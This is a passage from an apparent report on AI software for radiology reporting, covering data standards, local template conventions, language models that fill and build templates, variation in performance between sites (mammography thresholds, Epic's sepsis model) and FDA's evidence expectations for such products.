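| Cancer pathology datasets | Required items, such as tumour size and margins | Any of those items |

Conforming to a standard prevents some errors, such as a measurement without its unit. It also lets other software search reports and compare them over time. But a report can conform fully and still place a tumour in the wrong lung.

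Three standards cover the manufacturer's work. ISO 13485 sets requirements for the manufacturer's quality system, such as controlling documents, handling complaints and correcting faults. FDA has based its quality rules on this standard since February 2026. IEC 62304 covers the development and maintenance of software, with stricter requirements where a failure could do more harm. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates and reduces the risk from each, and evaluates the remaining risk. The standard lets the manufacturer decide how much risk is acceptable.

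A company that follows these three standards should have looked for ways in which its reports could mislead a doctor, so they have more to do with safety than the data standards. Still, an auditor can confirm that a company follows all three without measuring how many pneumothoraces its software misses. The company can also analyse only the templates it knows about, and a hospital often writes its own after the manufacturer has completed the risk file. (Whether a new template modifies the device is a separate legal question.)

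### Where local requirements come from

Some local requirements are compulsory. Since September 2024, for example, US rules have required mammography reports to place breast density in one of four set categories. A cancer registry may accept only its own codes for tumour stage, and a hospital that wants its cases counted must use those codes.

Other requirements come from habit and specialisation. A chest surgeon may want a nodule's exact size and its distance from the chest wall, while a family doctor mainly wants to know whether to refer the patient. Specialists in different parts of the body use different scales and measurements, so a department with ten specialist teams may have ten sets of conventions. Hospitals that write reports in a different language from the standard must also match each local phrase to an international code, and two hospitals may choose different codes for the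 same phrase.

An older record system that stores each report as one block of plain text discards any coded fields that arrive with it, and radiologists may never see the problem. Staff may then add abbreviations to the text so they can search for them later, and those abbreviations become another local requirement.

### Two conflicts over codes and categories

The first conflict involves LOINC, an international catalogue of codes for tests and observations. *Level of Practice and Alignment With the European Electronic Health Record Exchange* (Januário, 2026) compared the LOINC codes used for managing diabetes in Hungary and Portugal. The Hungarian set had 57 codes and the Portuguese set had 26, but only 14 appeared in both. A Portuguese system could therefore receive a valid Hungarian code and have no matching field for it.

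Januário attributes the mismatch to differences in how finely each country codes its data. Such differences arise easily in LOINC. For example, serum glucose has the code 2345-7 when a laboratory reports mass per volume and 14749-6 when it reports moles per volume. A doctor would recognise both as blood sugar, but software that searches for only one code would miss the other.

Breast imaging has a more dangerous conflict, because two scales give the same number different meanings. In the American College of Radiology's BI-RADS, category 3 means "probably benign". The chance of cancer is no more than 2%, and the usual advice is another scan after a short interval. The Royal College of Radiologists Breast Group introduced a five-point scale for the United Kingdom in 2009. Its category 3 covers indeterminate as well as probably benign findings and calls for further investigation. If software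 treats a British hospital's 3 as a BI-RADS 3, a woman who needs investigation now could wait six months for a repeat scan. A check for permitted values would not catch the error, because 3 is valid on both scales.

### Three size bands and one field in millimetres

Suppose Hospital B's template for chest CT has a free-text field for the size of a lung nodule. Radiologists there customarily type "small" for a nodule under 5 mm, "medium" for 5 to 10 mm and "large" for anything bigger. The standard field in the regional record system takes a number in millimetres, so Hospital B's interface converts "medium" to 7.5 mm, the middle of the band.

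The record system then applies a follow-up rule based on the Fleischner Society's 2017 guideline for nodules found by chance on CT. The guideline recommends no routine follow-up for a low-risk adult with a single solid nodule under 6 mm. For a nodule of 6 to 8 mm, it recommends another CT scan after 6 to 12 months. For a nodule above 8 mm, it recommends that doctors consider a CT scan at 3 months, a PET-CT scan or a biopsy.

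| Actual size | Local band | Number sent | Correct follow-up | Follow-up from the number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | Medium | 7.5 mm | None routinely | CT in 6 to 12 months |
| 7 mm | Medium | 7.5 mm | CT in 6 to 12 months | CT in 6 to 12 months |
| 9 mm | Medium | 7.5 mm | Consider CT at 3 months, PET-CT or biopsy | CT in 6 to 12 months |

The first patient gets an unnecessary scan and the third may wait months too long. Choosing another number would harm different patients. If the interface sent 5 mm for every medium nodule, the rule would recommend no routine follow-up for any of them. If it sent 10 mm, patients with the smallest medium nodules could be offered biopsies. "Large" is even harder to convert to a number because it has no upper limit and so no midpoint.

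The conversion also hides growth. A roughly round nodule that grows from 6 to 9 mm more than triples in volume, but both reports send 7.5 mm, so the record shows a stable nodule. Growth from 10 to 11 mm, however, moves a nodule from "medium" to "large" and could look like a sudden jump.

The value of 7.5 mm still passes the interface test, which checks that the field contains a number, the unit is millimetres and the code for nodule diameter is valid. Kazemzadeh and Naderi recommend testing clinical correctness as well as conformance. They also want a measurement to keep the same value when software exports it in both DICOM and FHIR formats. Even that comparison would miss this error if the interface created both exports from the word "medium", because both would contain 7.5. A better test would start with a nodule known to measure 9 mm and check whether 9 mm reaches the record system.

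FHIR also allows a sender to give a range, so Hospital B could send "5 to 10 mm". The follow-up rule would then need to pass the case to a person whenever the range crossed one of its limits. A range would be safer than an invented number, but it would create work that an exact measurement would avoid.

A German study shows the same gap between valid format and correct content in real reports. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale*, Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn a Munich hospital's free-text archive into 2.4 million structured reports. Every structured report had a valid format and followed its template's fields. But when radiology residents checked a separate sample of 920 reports against the originals, they edited 11.3% of the 24,638 fields. Only 39 of the 513 X-ray reports needed no edits. Many of the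 edits were probably minor, since the model's text was very close in meaning to the corrected version, but the format check could not distinguish minor errors from serious ones.

### A common core with local extensions

The usual remedy is a common core of fields that every site must complete in the same way, with extensions that each site controls. For a nodule, the core would include its diameter in millimetres, its location and the date of the earlier scan used for comparison. Hospital B's software could still show referrers the word "medium" by working it out from the diameter. Converting a diameter to a band is safe because every diameter belongs to exactly one band.

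Kazemzadeh and Naderi propose a design along these lines. Their sample record describes a 7 mm nodule in the right upper lobe. It stores the size as a number, along with the earlier size, the matching images from both scans and the radiologist's approval. The template's name includes a version number. The software would collect most of these data from dictation and measurements, because radiologists tend to resist systems that make them fill in forms. The readable sentence and the coded data come from the same reviewed finding.

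The design would prevent the problem at Hospital B, but only if radiologists entered the measurement. The sample record uses placeholder codes for the nodule and its location, so the hospital must still choose the actual codes. The two authors have not tested whether hospitals would choose them consistently.

Puttkammer and colleagues applied part of this idea in a library of 150 templates. A base template defines the sections for one type of examination, such as a chest CT, and a derived template adds sections for a particular question, such as a suspected blood clot in the lung. The software merges the two when it processes a report. A researcher can then search all chest CT reports by the same field name, whatever the reason for the scan.

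However, if both templates define a section with the same name, the merging rule keeps the derived template's definition. A local template could change "nodule size" from a measurement to a size range while keeping the standard name. Hospitals that share data would need a stricter rule that lets sites add fields but not redefine the core. The library's common structure is also incomplete, because 51 of the 150 templates, including all 30 for ultrasound, have no base template.

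Every template also needs a version number. Suppose Hospital B moves the boundary between "small" and "medium" from 5 to 6 mm. A 5 mm nodule is medium under the old template and small under the new one, so it appears to have shrunk. A reader can recognise the false change only if each report records which version the radiologist used.

This approach takes continuing work. If two radiologists each spent one hour a year reviewing each of 150 templates, the reviews would take 300 hours a year, not including time to test any changes. A correction to a base template reaches all its derived templates automatically, which saves editing, but someone still has to check that they all work. Each registry and record system that receives the data may need a new mapping.

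Language models could reduce the work of drafting reporting templates. *ASTAR* (2026) describes a system that built a template from 4,215 reports of fetal brain MRI scans. The template outperformed two written by experts on measures including coverage and expert-rated usability, and it took hours to produce rather than weeks of committee meetings. But committees also settle disagreements about what every hospital must record, and faster drafting does not give hospitals a reason to accept the result.

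### How well language models follow templates

A model must first choose the right template. In the German study, the researchers developed their system at a Berlin hospital and tested it in Munich, using the openly available model gpt-oss-120B. Two senior radiologists had labelled 914 randomly selected reports with the best template or set of templates. The model chose the same template or set for 74.4% of them. The match rate was 83.0% for reports on a single body region but only 29.7% for reports on several. Each template is built around one main disease, so a patient with several diseases may not fit any single template.

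The model was more reliable at filling in a suitable template. Residents found unsupported content in 1.0% of X-ray reports and 1.5% of CT reports. Omissions were the most common error among the reports with the lowest similarity scores. The study covered only German reports, and the residents checked only X-ray and CT. The model was rearranging text a radiologist had already written, which is easier than drafting a report from an image.

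The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how four models follow a reporting template. Harrison.ai gave one chest X-ray, which showed lung tissue thickened in a pattern typical of scarring, to its own model, Harrison.Rad 1.5, and to GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. The prompt specified three headings in capitals and a line for each body region, including three lines that the models should use only if relevant.

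All four models followed the headings and layout. Harrison.Rad 1.5 and GPT-5.4 also left out all three optional lines. Claude added "Soft Tissue: Unremarkable", and Gemini added lines on the abdomen and soft tissue. Mall and colleagues conclude that the models differ in how well they follow conditional instructions rather than in whether they produce the right headings.

One X-ray cannot show how often any of these models follows such an instruction. The company also chose the case, wrote the report and based the template on the format its own software produces. Harrison.Rad 1.5 has not been cleared for clinical use.

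The answers also show that following a template and interpreting an image are different skills. GPT-5.4 followed the template exactly, but its impression began with a small opacity that it described as probably a minor collapse of lung tissue. It mentioned the thickening without naming scarring or interstitial lung disease, the group of conditions that includes scarring. Claude and Gemini both named interstitial lung disease, although their reports contained unnecessary lines. A test that scored only the layout would have ranked GPT-5.4's report above theirs. Scoring the clinical content of drafted reports is a larger problem.

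*TEMPLAR* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) examines how to build templates rather than follow them. The system divides reports by body region, extracts the findings and groups similar ones into fields. It then arranges the fields into a template, checks them against medical literature and tests the template on sample reports. If a field keeps losing detail, the system adds instructions for filling it. In one example, a field reduces "a 2.1-cm spiculated lesion in the right upper lobe" to "present", which loses even more information than Hospital B's size bands.

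The researchers used four collections of English-language reports on PET-CT and abdominal CT scans. They measured coverage, the share of clinical concepts in unseen reports that had a suitable field in the template. TEMPLAR averaged 84.4%, compared with 80.9% for its predecessor, ASTAR. TEMPLAR also rebuilt each report from its completed template, and the rebuilt reports agreed with the originals much better than those of competing methods.

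Adding fields did not always improve the reports, though. On one PET-CT collection, a step that broadened coverage made the rebuilt reports less faithful to the originals. The largest improvement came later, when the system revised the template and added instructions for preserving detail. A hospital that adds fields to a template should therefore check what radiologists or software put in them.

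The study also tested templates on collections they were not built from. A template built from one set of PET-CT reports covered about 85% of the concepts in another set, close to the 88% for a template built from that second set. For abdominal CT, the transferred template covered 44%, compared with 90% for one built from the receiving collection. A template copied from another hospital can therefore work well or omit more than half of what local radiologists report.

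These results come from small test sets of 40 to 277 reports each, and language models judged the coverage. Experts rated TEMPLAR's templates highest on three collections, but preferred another model's template on the fourth. Hu and colleagues caution that their results do not establish clinical safety. They also did not test whether a model would follow a template that a hospital had already written.

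### What the European Health Data Space will require

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) created the European Health Data Space, a common system for using and exchanging health records, and made imaging studies and their reports a priority category of data. According to EY's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327*, healthcare providers will have to register patients' data electronically in a health record system. Each record system must include one software component for exchanging data and another for logging access to the data.

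Record systems must also follow a common European exchange format. According to the European Parliament's *European Health Data Space*, the regulation generally applies from 26 March 2027. The main duties for imaging reports begin on 26 March 2031, two years after those for patient summaries and electronic prescriptions. The same date applies to laboratory and other diagnostic results, which should include pathology reports.

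The regulation affects reporting software in two ways. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy on medical device rules, counts radiology information systems as health record systems, so a product that stores and manages reports may have to meet the requirements directly. Other reporting systems come under Article 27 if they are medical devices and their manufacturer claims they work with the required components of record systems. The manufacturer must then prove the device meets the requirements for data exchange and logging. The same applies to high-risk AI systems that are not medical devices.

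Ringholm's *Relation to Union law governing medical devices* points out an apparent mistake in Article 27. The article refers only to Section 2 of the regulation's second annex, but the Commission said informally in December 2025 that manufacturers must meet the whole annex. Informal advice cannot amend a law, but a cautious manufacturer would still prepare to meet the whole annex. A manufacturer could avoid Article 27 by making no claim about record systems, but few hospitals would want a reporting product without that claim.

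The exchange format is still being developed, so hospitals cannot yet be sure exactly which fields an imaging report will need. In November, Redacción Médica's *Un paso más hacia la historia clínica única* (2026) reported on a Commission measure to let people download their health data for free in a standard form. On 7 December, ICT&health's *EU consultatie over technische EHDS-specificaties* (2026) reported that the Commission was asking for comments on the format.

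Many existing records would probably need a lot of changes to match the European format. Januário analysed 30 survey responses on how closely records already matched it. Only 46% of the fields in patient summaries were structured, compared with 35% in laboratory reports and 28% in hospital discharge reports. The survey was small and did not include imaging reports, but those also contain a lot of free text.

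The United States is reducing its requirements for health record software. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule published in October, removes some certification criteria and revises others to ease the burden on developers and healthcare providers. The criteria under review included sending data to cancer registries, so an American pathology department should check what its record supplier will continue to support.

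The European regulation does not apply in Great Britain, so Hospital C does not have to meet the regulation's 2031 deadline. Hospital B does, and it would benefit from recording nodules in millimetres well before then. If it keeps using size bands, someone will have to remeasure old images whenever a doctor needs to know how fast a nodule has grown.

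## How much does performance vary between sites and settings?

The same AI software can work well at one hospital and poorly at another, even when neither has changed the model. Blum, Morant and colleagues tested one breast-screening product on three makes of scanner in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026). At the same threshold, it flagged 5.0% of the mammograms from one scanner and 23.5% from another. Performance also depends on the patients, the local style of reporting and what clinicians do with the output. Tuning the software to a site usually helps but sometimes fails. Most of the evidence concerns detecting disease rather than drafting text.

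### Disease rates and patient mix

At the three invented hospitals, the share of correct flags depended on both the threshold and the disease rate. To isolate the effect of disease rate, suppose software has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for a finding, and two hospitals each run it on 1,000 patients.

| Patients with the finding | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Missed cases |
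|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 69% | 20 |
| 2% | 18 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 16% | 2 |

If p is the share of patients with the finding, the share of flags that are right is:

(sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The software is equally accurate at both hospitals, but more than four in five flags are wrong at the second. A negative result is more reassuring at the second hospital, because only 2 of its 884 unflagged patients have the finding, compared with 20 of 740 at the first.

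Sensitivity and specificity can also vary with the type of patient. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's software on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS screening services. Among women attending for the first time, the software would have recalled 7.1% for further tests, compared with 11.8% for the first human reader. Among returning women, it would have recalled more than the readers did, probably because readers can compare a returning woman's mammogram with her earlier ones, while the software uses only the current images. A service with many first-time attenders would therefore see a benefit that another service might not.

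### A scanner update in Aberdeen

A study published in 2023 gave an early warning that scanners may affect performance. Researchers ran Mia, a CE-marked product from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on the mammograms of 55,916 women screened in Aberdeen, Scotland, between 2016 and 2019. In UK screening, two people normally read each mammogram, and further review settles disagreements. That process had recalled 5.0% of the women, while Mia would have recalled 47.7% at the manufacturer's preset threshold.

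Mia was still good at telling cancers from healthy breasts, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.95. AUC is the probability that a patient with the disease gets a higher score than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AUC is calculated across all possible thresholds, so it cannot show whether the one in use is suitable. Kheiron had not previously evaluated Mia on this scanner model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, and the preset threshold was far too low for that scanner.

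Kheiron used 16,204 of Aberdeen's screens to calculate a new threshold for Mia. Recalls then jumped at four of the five scanners, on different dates, each time after an update to the scanner's own software. At the new threshold, Mia's monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% before the updates and from 23.8% to 38.6% after them. The first human reader's accuracy barely changed. Another company's software update had made the threshold unsuitable, although Mia itself was unchanged.

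Kheiron finally replaced the single threshold with one for each version of the scanner software. On 45,444 mammograms kept for testing, recalls fell from 21,929 to 5,896, and the number of cancers flagged fell from 298 to 277 out of 303. The first human reader had recalled 2,446 women and found 261 of the cancers.

Sharma and Ng (2023) were more optimistic, judging from 275,900 mammograms that AI could maintain or improve the standard of care across different screening programmes and scanners. Ng works for Kheiron. The two results are compatible if someone sets the threshold separately for each scanner, and Blum and colleagues cite the larger study in support of doing so.

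### Separate thresholds for each scanner or service

ProFound AI gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 100. Blum and colleagues used 22,673 Swiss mammograms to compare a single score threshold with a separate threshold for each scanner. The best single threshold was 23, while the best separate thresholds were 37 for the Siemens scanner, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips.

| Scanner | Flagged: single threshold | Flagged: own threshold | Sensitivity: single threshold | Sensitivity: own threshold | Radiologists' sensitivity |
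|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 12.9% | 90.5% | 87.8% | 83.8% |
| GE | 22.7% | 17.2% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 95.2% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 8.4% | 65.7% | 77.1% | 94.3% |

Setting a separate threshold for each scanner reduced the share of mammograms flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, and the software caught 111 of 130 cancers instead of 109. It caught four more on the Philips scanner but two fewer on the Siemens. Even with a separate threshold for the Philips scanner, the software missed 8 of the 35 cancers on its mammograms, while the radiologists had missed 2. The researchers suspect that the manufacturer trained the software on too few Philips images, a problem that no threshold can fix. They suggest that a service may have to stop using the software on such a scanner, although the product's licence covered all three scanners.

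The study included too few cancers to choose the thresholds on one set of mammograms and test them on another, so its estimate of the benefit of separate thresholds is probably somewhat too high.

Local tuning can also fail because the data are old. Kelly and colleagues set a threshold for each NHS service using its own mammograms from about 2016. In late 2023 they began running the software in the background at two London services with 12 screening sites. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, whereas the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The software's AUC was 0.98, the same as in the older data.

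After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds to keep the software's recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. One service met that target, with a recall rate of 6.7% for the software and 4.7% for the first reader, but at the other the software's rate was still 10%, against 4.7%. Scanners had changed since 2016, and in the older data the software had already recalled 10.9% of women on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, compared with 6.3% on its predecessor. The Dimensions had also caused problems for Mia in Aberdeen, so the problem affected more than one company's AI.

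Software can be useful even if its threshold is imperfect. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of Mia on 10,889 women in Aberdeen during 2023. The service paused changes to its scanners for the study. Kheiron advised recalibrating the software first, but time and governance constraints prevented this, so the researchers used thresholds from the earlier data.

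Readers then rechecked 1,345 mammograms that Mia had flagged and routine reading had not recalled. They called back 55 women and found 11 cancers, about one for every 122 mammograms rechecked, in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found. A faulty data connection was a bigger obstacle than the threshold. Images from 4,992 women (29.1%) never reached the software because a computer session timed out after 30 minutes of inactivity.

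### Epic's sepsis model before and after local training

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic, a supplier of patient record software, offers hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552).

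Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Part of the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's came from how each defined sepsis. Epic had used billing codes and dated sepsis from when a clinician acted, while the Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and ignored alerts that came after treatment had begun. Later tests elsewhere produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

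Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The second version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. All four had trained the model locally, so the study cannot separate the effect of local training from Epic's other improvements.

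The sites still differed after local training. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could use 37. Michigan would miss more cases if it used Emory's threshold. False alarms also varied, and not only because of disease rates. Sepsis was more common at Michigan than at MetroHealth in Cleveland, but only 13% of Michigan's alerts were correct, compared with 20% of MetroHealth's. This is because specificity was 83% at Michigan and 96% at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues found weaker results at the specialist centres, whose patients tended to stay longer and develop sepsis later.

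Performance can vary as much within a hospital as between hospitals. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) silently ran a locally trained copy of the model in a health system with nine hospitals. For predicting sepsis within eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Over whole hospital visits, it was 0.88 at the academic hospitals and 0.90 at the community ones. Changing only the definition of sepsis moved the whole-visit AUC between 0.85 and 0.94.

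*Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (2026) gives a clearer comparison of default and local versions of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The unchanged model had AUCs of 0.834 and 0.868 on two outside databases but 0.489 on one from Amsterdam, slightly worse than guessing. After local adaptation, its AUCs ranged from 0.955 to 0.986.

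Such large gains call for some caution. The systematic review *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (2026) notes that good results on a hospital's own data may reflect overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of the local records that do not hold elsewhere. Local training can also make a model slightly worse for other hospitals. In *Early recognition of sepsis-associated acute kidney injury*, adding one hospital's records to the training data for a kidney-injury model improved results at that hospital but slightly worsened them on the large US database that had supplied the rest of the data. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a version tuned for a neighbouring hospital will outperform the default.

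### Local wording

Differences in reporting style can make drafting software look less reliable than it is. Researchers often score a draft by comparing it with the report a radiologist wrote. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026), a study of nine chest X-ray models, points out that a draft may score differently against two reports that describe the same findings in different words.

*Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (2026) compared two versions of a model that drafts reports on EEGs (recordings of brain activity), one trained at the test site and one trained elsewhere. The version trained elsewhere scored 0.36 for matching words instead of 0.56, a drop of more than a third, but its score for similar meaning was only 7.8% lower. In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation* (2025), three chest X-ray models lost 3 to 15 points on text-similarity scores when researchers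 tested them on data from eight US states, but gained 3 to 4 points on labels for the organs involved.

Giving the software local examples helps it match the local style. The model in *Vision-Language Models for Automated 3D PET/CT Report Generation* (2025) used style templates from each hospital. At an outside hospital, this raised one phrase-matching score by 24 points on a 100-point scale. But familiar phrasing raises such scores, so a draft could improve on all of them and still miss a tumour.

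*From Prompt Optimization to Multi-Dimensional Credibility Evaluation* (2025) came closer to testing a hospital's own settings. Its researchers tested prompts written for liver MRI reports at one Chinese hospital on 1,009 reports from another. With the original prompts, two language models scored between 0.62 and 0.69 on a combined measure of credibility. Both scores rose to about 0.77 when the researchers adapted the terminology and replaced the examples with 25 local reports. This is a useful gain from a small amount of local data, but it comes from a single outside hospital.

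Some of the variation is in accuracy rather than style. *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* (2026) measured how accurately drafts described changes since an earlier scan, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The best system scored 0.266 at its home site and 0.196 at an outside one. Fewer of the outside site's reports mentioned any change, which may account for part of the drop.

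### How clinicians use the output

The same output can have different effects depending on how a hospital uses the software. De Vries and colleagues compared 17 ways of using Mia, most of them in simulations. As an extra check after normal reading, Mia increased cancers found by 10.4%, but also increased recalls by 11.3% and reading work by 6%. As a replacement for the second reader whenever it agreed with the first, it reduced reading work by 44% and missed one cancer that routine reading had found. The choice between these uses could affect results more than a small change in threshold.

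Individual users differ even more. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) measured how much physicians edited an AI scribe's draft notes. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. The vendor supplied this figure for only 960 of 7,545 notes, and heavy editing may reflect personal taste as much as poor drafts. Still, a physician who changes almost nothing will correct few of the software's mistakes.

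AI drafts can also make reports more alike. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, a study of junior radiologists, quality scores had a standard deviation of 0.50 with an AI draft and 0.80 without one. This suggests that the drafts helped most with the weakest reports. Drafts could also spread an error through a whole department if everyone accepts the same faulty sentence.

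### What carries over to drafted reports

The results on thresholds apply directly to any reporting system that turns a detection score into a sentence. If a scanner update raises the scores, the hypothetical chest X-ray tool will write "possible pneumothorax" more often, just as Mia's recall rate rose. Some systems write the report straight from the image and have no threshold to adjust, so a hospital using one may notice the problem later and have fewer ways to correct it.

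False alarms also add up when a draft covers many findings. Suppose a tool checks for 100 findings, has 99% specificity for each, and makes its errors independently. The chance that a healthy patient's draft contains at least one false finding is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 99.9% specificity, it is still about 10%. Real errors are not independent, so the figures will differ in practice. But a specificity that would be excellent in a product for one disease can be poor in a drafting tool.

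Drafts can also contain errors that detection studies do not measure, such as the wrong location or size. In *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026), Amy Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than 10 drafting models, said that the models are generally weak at both. She said they differ greatly, largely depending on whether their training images came from outpatient centres, emergency rooms or intensive care.

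Direct comparisons of drafted reports support her point about differences between models. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (2026), three chest radiologists rated reports on emergency patients without knowing who or what had written them. They recorded the most serious grade of disagreement in 5.3% of ratings for the best of five models and 43.0% for the worst, compared with 13.9% for the original radiologists' reports. A hospital's choice of product may therefore matter more than any setting, but the study covered only one group of emergency patients, so the ranking might not hold in an outpatient clinic.

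Results for a single system can also change with the patients. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026) describes a chest X-ray study in which reviewers rated AI reports as equal to or better than clinicians' reports in 77.7% of cases in one dataset and 56.1% in another. Studies of live use have so far shown less about such differences. For example, Huang and colleagues studied Northwestern's drafting tool in a single health system, so their results do not show how it would perform with another hospital's patients and templates.

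## What evidence do regulators expect before a product is sold?

Before a reporting system goes on sale, regulators expect its manufacturer to show that it works on patients whose data was not used to develop it, and that clinicians can use its output safely. FDA has described this evidence in the most detail, including what a manufacturer should disclose about settings that users can change. EU law sets broader requirements and leaves more decisions to the manufacturer and its notified body. Great Britain still relies mainly on rules that predate modern AI. None of the three regimes specifies how many configurations a manufacturer should test.

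### FDA's 2025 draft guidance

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes what a manufacturer should include in an application for any AI device. The agency issued it as a draft in January 2025 and had not finalized it by October 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, for documents the agency will publish if resources permit. Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) that the final version is now among the top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October. Even the final version would only make recommendations, but manufacturers usually follow FDA's recommendations because its reviewers do too.

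The FDA wants test data that the developers never saw, generally from different hospitals than the training data, because a model can learn to recognise a hospital instead of a disease. For example, if every patient with a pneumothorax had their X-ray on the same machine, the model might learn the look of that machine's images. It would then seem accurate on a test set with the same flaw.

Developers can remove duplicate or incomplete records from their training data, but they should process test data only as the finished product would in ordinary use. Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient* sums this up as a rule that test data should not be cleaned. The test should therefore include blurred bedside X-rays if the product will have to read them.

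The manufacturer must also explain its reference standard, meaning how it established the right answer for each case. If radiologists decided which X-rays showed a pneumothorax, FDA asks how many radiologists took part, what qualifications they had, what information they saw and how much they disagreed. It recommends that each radiologist work without knowing the others' answers.

FDA asks for results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, site and equipment, all with confidence intervals. These intervals are wide for small subgroups. Suppose a manufacturer tests its tool on 300 X-rays with a pneumothorax and the tool finds 270, a sensitivity of 90%. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 86% to 93%. If only 30 of those X-rays came from one make of scanner and the tool found 27, the sensitivity is again 90%, but the interval runs from 74% to 97%, which is too wide to show that the tool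 works well on that scanner.

Validation also has to show that people can operate and understand the device. FDA's definition of a user includes the administrators who decide how to deploy the device and the clinicians who read its output. In a usability test of a reporting system, a radiology administrator could therefore set a threshold and explain what will change.

### What FDA wants to know about settings

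In the same draft, FDA asks manufacturers to describe every element that a user can configure, such as alert thresholds, software inputs, model parameters and visual aids like heatmaps. Manufacturers should state who makes each choice, what training that person needs, and whether the choice applies to one patient, one site or a whole hospital network. They should also describe how the choice could affect clinical decisions.

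If the product offers several operating points, the labelling should give its performance at each one, including for subgroups. It should also explain when each is appropriate and how a clinician can tell which one is in use. Knowing this would help a doctor who works at both Hospital A and another hospital with a higher threshold, because the same sentence in a draft would reflect a different level of suspicion at each hospital.

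To meet these requests, the manufacturer of a tool with 20 findings, three operating points and six subgroups would need to report 360 pairs of sensitivity and specificity figures. Many would be based on very few patients, so a manufacturer has a good reason to offer fewer settings.

FDA also asks manufacturers to explain what happens when an input is missing, if its absence could stop the device from producing an output. Hospital C's software doesn't quite fit that wording, because without earlier images it still writes a draft but cannot describe changes over time. A careful manufacturer would report results with and without the earlier images anyway.

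FDA asks for a description of "all" configurable elements, which includes templates and prompts, although its examples do not mention them. It explains how to measure performance for operating points but not for different templates.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

Products that write free text are harder to test in this way. FDA acknowledges that "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for its traditional methods, as Eglovitch reported in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026). In its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency asks for views on an alternative inspired by how doctors are examined and licensed.

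FDA's discussion paper is not draft or final guidance, and FDA states that it changes no policy and sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications. The paper also leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The comment period ended on 19 October 2026. Covington warned in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could still be years away, because FDA's main guidance on AI devices came years after a similar paper in 2019. However, Taylor reports that draft guidance on generative AI is a priority for the current fiscal year, so manufacturers may have a shorter wait this time.

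Manufacturers of drafting tools have few earlier products to copy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) identifies the disputed clearance K253281 as a product from UpDoc, cleared on 23 December 2025. In Innolitics' account, the product's language model handles conversation, with a fixed protocol behind it. A manufacturer can test a fixed protocol far more completely than a free-text report, so this clearance is a poor guide to the evidence a drafting tool would need.

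### The two-axis risk grid

FDA would judge the risk of each generative function by what it does and by the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the activity axis:

- information that does not direct anyone to act, such as a risk score for heart disease
- information that directs action, such as strong advice to seek emergency care
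- action under a health professional's supervision
- fully autonomous action

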